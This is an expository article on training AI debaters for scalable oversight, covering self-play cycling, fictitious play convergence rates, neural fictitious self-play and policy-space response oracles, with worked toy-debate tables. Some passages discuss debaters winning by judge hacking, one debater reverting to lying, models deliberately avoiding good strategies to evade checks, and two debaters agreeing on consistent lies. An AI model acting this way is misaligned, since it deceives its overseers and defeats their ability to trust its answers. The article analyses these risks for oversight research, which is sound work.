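# Self-play, fictitious play and population methods for training debaters

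## Debate as a two-player game and what training should find

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check without help. Two models argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and training makes each model more likely to argue the way winners do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that the best way to win such an argument is to be right. The method is part of scalable oversight, a field that studies how people or weaker models can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

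The 2018 proposal uses debates to produce a training signal. After training, a debater can state its answer without a debate. Developers can also have two finished models argue before answering a user, but the proposal doesn't require this.

The hope that the winner of a debate will be right applies when both debaters play as well as possible. A half-trained debater may win with tricks that a better opponent would expose, so whether winners are right depends heavily on how close training comes to best play. Game theorists and machine-learning researchers have several procedures for approaching best play. The simplest is self-play, in which a model trains against its current version. In others, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past play or trains against a population of opponents.

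### The 2018 proposal

In a debate, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge is in principle a human, but because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates.

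"AI Safety via Debate" centrally claims that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. One of its examples shows why this might be true. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number at a time. Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no winning reply. The judge follows only one path through a tree with a million leaves, which is enough to settle the question because a strong opponent chose it.

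Irving and colleagues generalised this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, computations that stay feasible as problems grow) can check a single unopposed answer to any problem in the class NP. If two debaters play optimally, as the theorem assumes, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class widely believed to be far larger, which includes perfect play in many board games.

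The paper's one experiment also came close to assuming optimal play. The judge was a classifier trained in advance to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing them. Both debaters chose their pixels by a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated continuations per move with full access to the judge, and neither was trained. The result is therefore evidence about what near-optimal play yields in a small game, but not evidence that training would find such play, which the paper lists as a separate hope.

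### Proposer and critic

Some recent experiments with language models use an asymmetric form of the game, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses this form. The proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic writes a short critique, and a smaller language model judges whether the proposer's final answer is correct. A longer version gives the proposer a rebuttal. The researchers sample the judge eight times on each debate. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum rather than zero-sum. The equilibria are the same in both cases, because adding a constant to a player's reward doesn't change that player's preferences.

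The lopsided form loses one attraction of the original. Irving and colleagues stressed that nobody in their game has to lie, since both debaters may defend the same answer. A critic facing a correct solution, however, earns most by getting it rejected. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt telling the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward still favors rejection. Much therefore depends on the judge, and on how hard it is to win by judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's errors.

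Both forms rely on reinforcement learning. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, drawing one, and repeating. Its weights define a policy, a rule giving the probability of each response to each prompt. Typically, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the trainer scores each one with a reward and adjusts the weights to make responses scoring above the average more probable and the others less probable. Thousands of these steps can change the model's behaviour a great deal. In debate the reward comes from the judge, whose weights usually stay frozen. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one set of weights plays both roles under different prompts, and about half of each batch trains each role.

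In debate, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's reward depends partly on an opponent that is also learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that a player can correctly treat its opponent as part of the environment while the opponent's policy is fixed, but not once both players are changing. The usual picture of a model climbing towards a higher score is then wrong, because each player's update changes how the other's policies score.

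### Strategies, equilibria and exploitability

A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation that might arise in a game. A player with a pure strategy always does the same thing in the same situation, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities. A language model that samples its text already plays a mixed strategy.

The proposer's expected reward is u(x, y) when the proposer plays strategy x and the critic plays strategy y. In proposer-critic debate, this is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. The proposer aims to maximize u, and the critic aims to minimize it. A best response to y is a strategy x that makes u(x, y) as large as possible, and a best response to x is a strategy y that makes it as small as possible. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, which means neither player can gain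 by changing strategy alone.

Two-player zero-sum games have a further property, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games with finitely many pure strategies:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

The left side is the highest payoff the proposer can guarantee against any critic, and the right side is the lowest payoff the critic can hold any proposer to. The number they share is called the minimax value, or the value, of the game. The strategies that achieve these guarantees are exactly the ones that make up the Nash equilibria. An equilibrium is a sensible training target here because a proposer that reaches one will get at least the value of the game, even against a new and stronger critic.

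Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies falls short of this. For a pair (x, y) it is

max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

The first term is what the best possible proposer would score against this critic, and the second is what this proposer would score against the best possible critic. At an equilibrium both terms equal the value, so the difference is zero; anywhere else it is positive. The critic's share of the difference is the first term minus the value, and the proposer's share is the value minus the second term. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) calls this difference the duality gap, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) divides it by two. Computing the difference exactly means finding true best responses, which *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes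 as intractable in large games because it requires going through the whole game tree.

### A toy debate

For example, suppose a proposer can answer a mathematics question in two ways. A rigorous answer (R) sets out every step in dense prose. A slick answer (S) reads well but fudges some steps. The critic can check the algebra (C) or attack the wording (W). The table gives the probability that the judge accepts the answer.

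| | Critic checks the algebra (C) | Critic attacks the wording (W) |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer is rigorous (R)** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Proposer is slick (S)** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The critic must choose its attack without knowing whether the answer is rigorous or slick. If it could tell, it would attack the wording of rigorous answers and check the algebra of slick ones. The proposer would then get 0.4 for rigour and 0.3 for slickness, so it would always be rigorous. Real critics do read the answer first, but Irving and colleagues noted that limited capacity can make a game in which players see everything behave like one with hidden information. A critic that cannot quickly see whether a long solution is sound is in much the same position as the critic in this game.

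With the table's current payoffs, best responses form a cycle, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. The critic's best response to a rigorous proposer is to attack the wording, which cuts acceptance from 0.8 to 0.4. The proposer's best response is then to be slick, which raises acceptance to 0.7. The critic switches to attacking the algebra, and acceptance drops to 0.3. The proposer then returns to rigour, which brings acceptance back to 0.8, and the cycle repeats.

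The equilibrium is therefore mixed, and each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent, since a player who strictly preferred one option would stop mixing. Let the proposer be rigorous with probability p. Acceptance is then 0.3 + 0.5p if the critic checks the algebra and 0.7 − 0.3p if it attacks the wording. These are equal when 0.8p = 0.4, so p = 0.5. Let the critic check the algebra with probability q. Acceptance is then 0.4 + 0.4q if the proposer is rigorous and 0.7 − 0.4q if it is slick. These are equal when 0.8q = 0.3, so q = 0.375. Substituting either probability gives a value of 0.55.

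A proposer who always plays R gets only 0.4 against a critic who has learned to attack the wording. This is 0.15 below the value of the game, so the proposer's exploitability is 0.15. A proposer who always plays S loses 0.25 to a critic who checks the algebra. Rigour is the safer of the two pure strategies, but a proposer who is always rigorous still scores below the value because the judge is swayed by attacks on wording.

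### Why self-play can go round without settling

In the crudest form of self-play, the players take turns switching to the best response to the other's latest strategy. In the toy debate, this takes them around the circle forever. Each switch improves the player's result against the current opponent, but the exploitability of the pair keeps moving between 0.3 and 0.5. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play makes overall progress if beating the latest opponent also means beating the earlier ones, which is not the case in cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors.

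Smaller steps do not cure this. The payoff in the toy debate can be rewritten as

u = 0.55 + 0.8 (p − 0.5)(q − 0.375)

The proposer gains by raising p whenever q is above 0.375, and the critic gains by raising q whenever p is below 0.5. If both follow their gradients continuously, the point (p, q) moves in a circle around the equilibrium. If they update simultaneously in discrete steps, the point spirals outwards. With a step size of 0.1, its distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 217 steps until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

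The same behaviour occurs across a broad family of learning rules that includes gradient methods and multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards options in proportion to how well they have scored. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that when these rules run in continuous time on any zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives every option some probability, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The time averages of the two players' strategies do approach an equilibrium, and fictitious play, which responds to averages, uses a similar fact. When updates are discrete and simultaneous, *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) describes the same outward drift as in the toy debate. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights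 against itself on rock-paper-scissors, starting near the equilibrium of one third each. After two thousand steps, the first player's probability of Rock had gone from 0.40 to 0.138.

All this can be easy to miss in a training log. Suppose the toy debaters circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.3. The proposer's reward then stays within 0.04 of 0.55, the value of the game, so the reward curve looks roughly as flat as it would at equilibrium. But the pair's exploitability never drops below 0.09 and at times reaches 0.19.

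It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The theorems concern small games with known options. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but those are games of perfect information. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably can converge in such games but may oscillate when information is hidden. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably, and they described a cycle that debate in particular might fall into. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to catch lies because there are none left to catch. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. They thought that training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages can sometimes prevent such cycles, but is not guaranteed to.

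### Reaching an equilibrium and reaching an honest one

If training finds the equilibrium of the toy debate, the proposer gives slick answers half the time, and the judge accepts them as often as rigorous ones. Further training will not help, because neither player can gain by changing strategy. The problem is in the payoffs, because attacks on the wording lead the judge to reject too many sound answers. If the judge accepted rigorous answers under such attacks with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the equilibrium proposer would be rigorous two thirds of the time. If that probability were above 0.7, rigorous answers would do better than slick ones whatever the critic did.

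A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the opponent does. A dominant honest strategy would make training easier as well as safer, since the proposer's direction of improvement would no longer depend on the critic. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that is dominant for each player to follow honestly and correctly. It contrasts this with an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, which guarantees only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply. That reply may depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways, and a critic would have to discover it during training.

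Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat the two achievements separately. Writing mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, they set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained system. One claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better with any other policy, including policies far from the current one. Another is that in every such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases. The evidence for the second claim concerns the protocol and the judge, so it can't show whether training has converged. For convergence they suggest looking for diminishing returns from training, but the circling debaters above would seem to meet that test too. A stronger check they suggest is to freeze the proposer, keep training the critic,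 and see whether the proposer's reward falls. They propose it for catching models that deliberately avoid exploring good strategies, but it would also expose a proposer whose current strategy is only one stage of a cycle.

Even the adversarial set-up is open to question once debaters have to learn. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory mostly analysed the game for a judge whose behaviour the debaters know, and that a learner may not be able to find a winning strategy even if one exists. In their model, the debaters must infer how the judge decides from one verdict per question. They construct cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a bounded number of mistakes. However, those cooperating debaters share the aim of getting answers right, which an overseer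 cannot assume. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it, because two models rewarded together could agree on a consistent set of lies.

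## Fictitious play and how fast it converges

The toy debaters circle because each responds only to the opponent's latest strategy. In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's whole history of play. George Brown proposed it in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published it in 1951 as a way to solve zero-sum games by repeated calculation.

### Brown's procedure on the toy debate

In the first round each player picks any pure strategy. After every round, each player counts how often the opponent has used each pure strategy so far and treats those frequencies as a mixed strategy. Each then plays a pure best response to it, both moving at once, and the counts go up by one. If x̄ₜ is a player's average strategy after t rounds and b is the best response it plays next, then

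x̄ₜ₊₁ = (t · x̄ₜ + b) / (t + 1)

The output is the pair of averages, not the last pair of moves.

In the toy debate, the proposer switches between rigour (R) and slickness (S) when the critic's average crosses its equilibrium value, q = 0.375. The critic switches between checking the algebra (C) and attacking the wording (W) when the proposer's average crosses its equilibrium value, p = 0.5. If an average lands exactly on its equilibrium value, the other player's options tie, and that player takes the one listed first in the payoff table, which is R for the proposer and C for the critic. Asterisks mark the moves decided by this rule.

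| Round | Proposer | Critic | R so far | C so far | Average p (R) | Average q (C) | Exploitability of the averages | Exploitability × rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | C | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| 2 | R | W | 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.4 |
| 3 | R | W | 3 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 4 | S | W | 3 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 5 | S | W | 3 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
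| 6 | S | W | 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| 7 | S | C* | 3 | 2 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.5 |
| 8 | S | C | 3 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| 9 | R* | C | 4 | 4 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| 10 | R | C | 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| 11 | R | C* | 6 | 6 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.082 | 0.9 |
| 12 | R | W | 7 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0.9 |

The averages move around the equilibrium and get closer to it, though not steadily. Exploitability jumps from 0.050 to 0.082 in round 11. By round 46 it is 0.041, and it first reaches 0.01 in round 650.

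### Why the average converges and the latest strategy need not

The moves never settle, even though their average converges. Game theorists call this average-iterate convergence without last-iterate convergence. Every move in fictitious play is a pure strategy, so the latest pair is as exploitable in round 650 as in round 1, and as exploitable as in the crudest self-play. The proposer is rigorous for three rounds, slick for five, rigorous for nine, slick for twelve and rigorous for seventeen. It switches less often over time, but each switch is still a complete change of strategy. A developer who ran fictitious play and deployed the final strategy would get a proposer that is always rigorous or always slick. To play the average, the developer would have to pick a past round at random for each new debate and use the strategy from that round.

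One more round can shift an average over t rounds by at most about 1/t, which explains why the average slows down but not why it approaches an equilibrium. The explanation for that uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy from the start. The last column of the table shows total regret, the sum of the two players' regrets. Total regret divided by the number of rounds is exactly the exploitability of the two averages, so they approach equilibrium whenever total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

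Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) point out in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that total regret in fictitious play never falls. It stays level while both players' current moves remain best responses, and it rises only when a round stops one of those moves from being a best response. In the table this happens in rounds 3 and 11. The speed of convergence depends on how often it happens. In many games, when total regret is G, the players repeat their moves for roughly G rounds before a best response changes, and the change then adds a roughly constant amount to the regret. After s changes, total regret is proportional to s, while the number of rounds played is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + s, or about s²/2. Over t rounds, regret therefore grows like the square root of t, and exploitability shrinks like t^(−1/2).

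Rock-paper-scissors follows this pattern exactly. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the sequence of play when both players start with the same move and break ties in a fixed order: one round of the first move, three of the second, five of the third, seven of the first again, and so on through the odd numbers. After 9k² rounds, total regret is 4k. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the exploitability of the average strategies is 4/(9k), or about 1.33/√t, where t is the number of rounds. The latest pair of moves, such as Rock against Rock, always has an exploitability of 2.

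Even the average may not settle on one point if a game has many equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies a game in which the first player has two options and the second has three. Under two of the second player's options, the payoff depends on whether the players' choices match. The third gives the first player 1/4 whatever it does. The first player is then at equilibrium with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 on its first option. While its average lies inside that range, the second player keeps choosing the third option, so the first player has no reason to change and repeats the same move until its average leaves the range. The average swings between 1/4 and 3/4 indefinitely under any tie-breaking rule. Every point in the range is equally unexploitable, so the swinging doesn't harm the players. It might matter to an overseer, because if some equilibria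 in a debate were more honest than others, the one that training produced would depend partly on the round in which training stopped.

### Robinson's theorem and Karlin's conjecture

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Whatever the first moves and however the players break ties, the distance between the pair of averages and the set of equilibria goes to zero. Her proof proceeds by induction, removing one row or column of the payoff table at a time. She did not state a rate, but one follows from unravelling the induction. If the players have m and n pure strategies, exploitability after t rounds is at most a constant times

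t^(−1/(m+n−2))

The exponent is −1/2 in a two-by-two game like the toy debate, but the bound weakens quickly as games grow. When each player has ten strategies, the bound is proportional to t^(−1/18), and if the constant were 1, it would take 10^36 rounds to fall to 0.01.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is t^(−1/2) in all games. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, list the reasons for believing the conjecture. A version of fictitious play in continuous time converges faster, at a rate of 1/t. Close relatives that add some randomness to the choice of best response reach t^(−1/2) because they are no-regret methods, meaning that the player's regret grows more slowly than t against any opponent. Fictitious play is not a no-regret method. An opponent who can predict the next best response may beat it every round,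 so its guarantee depends on both players following the procedure.

### How the conjecture fell

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture, which allows the players to break ties in any way. Their game is hide-and-seek with n options, in which the seeker scores 1 for choosing the same option as the hider and 0 otherwise. Because the options are interchangeable, ties are common. With three options, the seeker first keeps choosing one of them while the hider evens up its counts on the other two. Both players then play a slow two-option game on those two, and its regret adds to the total. When that game ends, the seeker's counts are level and the cycle can start again. The same construction builds a four-option run from three-option runs, and so on up to n options, where exploitability falls only as t^(−1/n).

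This requires someone to repeatedly break ties in the most damaging way, which no natural player would do. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that, on the same hide-and-seek game, the rate returns to t^(−1/2) if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. Karlin's conjecture therefore survived in a weaker form that covers only players with a consistent tie-breaking rule or games in which no ties occur.

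Wang refuted the weaker form in 2025 with a game of ten strategies per player and no ties after the first round. Nine of the strategies form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play cycles through the copies, staying in each for a time proportional to t^(2/3). Payoffs between the copies cancel the progress made inside them, so each visit adds as much regret as starting rock-paper-scissors from scratch. Exploitability falls as t^(−1/3). The tenth strategy is played only in the first round, to set initial scores that prevent later ties.

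Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026) that fictitious play can converge even more slowly than t^(−1/3). For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game in which exploitability falls as t^(−1/k) and each player has only one best response in every round after the first. The game for k has (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player, or 11 for k = 3, 20 for k = 4 and 76 for k = 8. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof has passed the proof checker Lean.

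The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and builds each game from the previous one. All the games are symmetric, so both players always make the same move, and one set of scores covers both. A strategy's score is what it would have earned against all past play, and the highest score is half the total regret. In rock-paper-scissors, play divides into phases, each a run of all three moves. Phase q lasts for a number of rounds proportional to q and raises the highest score by one. After q phases, the highest score is of order q and the number of rounds is of order q², so regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds.

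The next game keeps rock-paper-scissors and adds two kinds of strategy. The first is an end marker, whose score stays just below the highest during a bundle of rock-paper-scissors phases and becomes the highest when the bundle ends. The players then choose it once, which gives the first of several reset strategies the highest score. The early resets lower all the old scores and the later ones raise them again, until the rock-paper-scissors moves have the same relative scores as near the start of the bundle, but at a higher level. The players then go through almost the same phases again.

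In its q-th cycle, the enlarged game runs phases q to 2q − 1, up to a fixed scale factor. These take order q² rounds and raise the highest score by about q. The resets take roughly another q² rounds. After q cycles, the highest score is of order q² and the number of rounds t is of order q³, so exploitability falls as t^(−1/3). Extending this game in the same way, with a new end marker and new resets, gives t^(−1/4), and so on. Much of the proof goes into choosing one fixed payoff table that makes the resets start at the right moment in every cycle, however long the cycles become.

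### What the rates mean in rounds

If exploitability after t rounds were exactly t^(−1/k), reaching 0.01 would take 100^k rounds, which is ten thousand for k = 2, a million for k = 3 and a hundred million for k = 4. Halving exploitability from there would multiply the rounds by four, eight and sixteen respectively. Constant factors also matter. Rock-paper-scissors and the toy debate both converge at the t^(−1/2) rate, but rock-paper-scissors needs about 17,800 rounds to reach 0.01 and the toy debate about 650.

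Mathematicians have proved that rate for only a few classes of game. It holds in two-by-two games, and in games whose payoff table has positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, if the players break ties in a fixed order. A debate would have this diagonal form if the proposer had to hide a flaw in one of n steps and the critic could inspect just one. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) added weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of moves, provided that both players start and break ties in the same way. The question is open for games with random payoffs, though simulations by Daskalakis and Pan suggested the faster rate there too. The slow games are elaborate constructions, and nothing suggests that debates resemble them. But a language-model debater has far too many pure strategies for Robinson's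 bound to be useful, so there is no proof that fictitious play between debaters would be fast.

### Faster variants

Small changes to the procedure can speed it up considerably. In optimistic fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's latest move twice when choosing a best response, in effect guessing that the opponent will repeat it. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimism Without Regularization* that total regret then stays below a constant in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, so exploitability falls as 1/t. In the toy debate, which is such a game, total regret never exceeds 0.6, and exploitability stays at or below 0.01 from round 60 onwards. Ordinary fictitious play, with the same start and tie-breaking rule, takes 650 rounds to first reach 0.01. The proof doesn't extend to larger games, but regret also stayed flat in experiments with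 fifteen strategies per player. Letting the players move in turns does not help by itself. In a simple matching game, regret still grows at least as fast as √t from nearly all starting points.

In *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022) have each player respond to the opponent's past moves plus the move the opponent would make next under ordinary fictitious play. They conclude that this is virtually always preferable to the ordinary version in matrix games, but are less sure that it is in reinforcement learning.

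Almost-greedy fictitious play changes the weight of the new move instead. Ordinary fictitious play gives that move a weight of 1/(t + 1). In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) search in each round for the weight that gives the lowest exploitability, with a tiny minimum weight to keep the process from getting stuck. They prove a convergence rate of 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game and which they could not bound. On a random game with fifty strategies per player, their method reached an exploitability of 0.0001 in about 4 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. The search is fast only because exploitability can be computed directly from a payoff table. For debaters, evaluating each candidate weight would require new best responses.

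### When the strategies are neural networks

In a small game, a player can find a best response by comparing a few totals. Finding even an approximate best response for a debater takes a training run, with reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the record until the reward stops rising. Ten thousand rounds of fictitious play would therefore require ten thousand training runs.

The average policy is also harder to represent with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally give a network that behaves like each of them half the time. A developer can instead store every past policy as a checkpoint and draw one at random for each debate, or train a single network to imitate the mixture (distillation).

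Playing the average of past strategies means drawing one of them per debate, not one per word. Suppose one past proposer opens with a rigorous argument 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the average gives them equal weight. After a rigorous opening, the speaker is the first proposer with probability 0.9, so the average should give that proposer's continuation a weight of 0.9, not 0.5. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, derived the general rule, which weights each past strategy by how likely it was to reach the current situation. In their poker experiments, an older version of fictitious play without this weighting gave noisy results and ended further from equilibrium. A network distilled from the past strategies learns this weighting automatically if it trains on whole games sampled from them, since most of the rigorous openings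 in its data will come from the first proposer.

Heinrich and colleagues relied on a 2006 generalisation of fictitious play by David Leslie and Edmund Collins, which allows approximate best responses and errors in the averages. It still converges in zero-sum games if the best responses' shortfall from optimal play shrinks to zero over time, the weight of each new strategy shrinks to zero but not too fast, and the errors in the average cancel out in the long run.

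Meeting the first condition sounds expensive, but consecutive rounds pose nearly the same problem. If a policy falls short of the best response to the current average by at most ε, and the next strategy enters the average with weight α, then the same policy falls short of the best response to the new average by at most

ε + α(r − ε)

where r is the range of possible payoffs. In a debate with rewards between 0 and 1, a proposer within 0.05 of a best response would still be within 0.0595 after an update with a weight of 0.01. Further training has to recover less than 0.01, so it makes sense to continue from the last best response and not to start again. Whether a fixed amount of training per round is enough to guarantee convergence was an open question in 2015.

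Heinrich and colleagues built on this with fictitious self-play, which repeats three steps. First, the agents play games using a mixture of their average strategies and their latest best responses. Each agent then improves its best response by reinforcement learning on its memory of games against the others. Finally, it updates its average strategy by supervised learning on its memory of its own best responses.

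*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduces neural fictitious self-play, which trains one neural network for the best response and another for the average strategy at the same time. The best-response network estimates the value of each available action and learns from a memory in which new experience overwrites old, so its best response is approximate. The average-strategy network learns to predict the agent's past best responses. Its memory uses reservoir sampling, which replaces stored items at random so that every moment of training is equally likely to be represented. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a window of recent behaviour, training diverged.

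When all agents learn at the same time, each needs opponents who play their averages. But an agent that always plays its average produces no examples of its best response, and the average can't be updated without them. Heinrich and Silver therefore have each agent play its best response in a small share of games, usually a tenth, and its average in the rest. Opponents then face the average shifted slightly towards the best response, which resembles the anticipatory variant. Progress stalled when agents played best responses in half of their games.

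With a share of one, the method becomes ordinary self-play that also records an average strategy. Heinrich and Silver tested this with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in a small poker game. The latest strategy was highly exploitable, as expected of a strategy that never randomises, but the recorded average did not approach an equilibrium either. They attribute this to the training data, which came from a narrow and fast-changing set of situations because the agents always played their latest strategies. Averaging saved checkpoints after ordinary self-play is therefore not a substitute for fictitious play, because the agents have to play against the averages during training.

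The average network is easy to adapt to language models because its training objective, raising the probability of past actions, is the same one used to fine-tune them on text. A reservoir of old debate transcripts could therefore be used to distil an average debater. The transcripts can't replace the opponent, though, because they don't contain replies to new arguments, so a network has to generate those during training. The best-response network is harder to adapt because it scores every available action. That is practical in poker, where a player can fold, call or raise, but not for whole arguments. A debater would have to learn its best responses with the policy-updating methods already used for language models, playing new debates against the distilled average or against stored checkpoints. DeepMind used stored checkpoints to train its StarCraft agent AlphaStar, with a variant called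 prioritized fictitious self-play.

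## Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past strategy equal weight, including poor ones from the first few rounds. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) instead measure how the stored policies score against one another and use the scores to compute the mixture to train against. The method generalises the double oracle algorithm, which works on ordinary payoff tables.

### The double oracle algorithm

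McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) devised the algorithm in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. Their example is a robot that must reach a goal while avoiding sensors that an opponent has hidden. A full payoff table would need a row for every possible path. But once the planner knows the odds of each sensor position, finding the best path is an ordinary shortest-path problem. An oracle is a procedure that returns a best response, and the algorithm uses one for each player.

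Each player starts with one arbitrary strategy. The algorithm solves a small game restricted to the strategies collected so far, which gives a mixture of strategies for each player. Each player's oracle then searches the full game for a best response to the opponent's mixture. The algorithm adds both responses to the small game and solves it again.

In the toy debate, suppose the proposer starts with rigour (R) and the critic with checking the algebra (C).

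| Iteration | Proposer has | Critic has | Solution of the small game | Proposer's best response | Critic's best response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | C | R against C | R, scoring 0.8 | W, allowing 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | R | C, W | R against W | S, scoring 0.7 | W, allowing 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | R, S | C, W | R with probability 0.5, C with probability 0.375 | none better than 0.55 | none better than 0.55 | 0 |

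The critic adds the attack on wording (W) after the first iteration, and the proposer adds slickness (S) after the second. The small game then contains every strategy in the full game, so its solution is the equilibrium. Fictitious play took 650 rounds to bring exploitability down to 0.01, but this comparison favors the double oracle because it had only two strategies per player to find.

The two best-response scores also bound the value of the game. After the second iteration, the bounds are 0.4 and 0.7. The gap between them is the exploitability of the pair of mixtures.

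The algorithm stops when neither oracle returns a new strategy. Each player's best response in the full game is then already in the small game, so neither player can gain by deviating from the small game's equilibrium. That equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game. With exact best responses, the algorithm must reach this point in any finite game, because every earlier iteration adds at least one new strategy. A user can also stop sooner, when the gap is small enough.

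The method saves time by leaving strategies out of the small game. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues solved the game in 47 iterations and 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game by linear programming took 104.2 seconds. The small game never included more than 48 of the placements.

### From payoff tables to trained policies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the strategies with neural-network policies and the exact oracles with reinforcement learning. For debaters, their loop would run as follows:

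1. Play every stored proposer against every stored critic many times, and enter the average rewards in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table for a mixture over proposers and a mixture over critics.
3. Train a new proposer against critics drawn from the critics' mixture, and a new critic against proposers drawn from the proposers' mixture. The stored policies stay frozen.
4. Add both new policies to the population and return to the first step.

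The opponents in the third step are frozen, so training each new policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. As in fictitious play, the final output is a mixture of stored policies. If each role has K stored policies, adding one to each creates 2K + 1 new pairings to play.

The solver in the second step can be any rule that turns the table into a mixture. Several familiar training regimes correspond to particular solvers.

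| Opponents that the new policy trains against | Resulting regime |
|---|---|
| Only the opponent policy that is still training | Self-play |
| Only the latest stored policy | Alternating best responses, the crudest form of self-play |
| All stored policies equally, repeats included | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium mixture of the payoff table | Double oracle |

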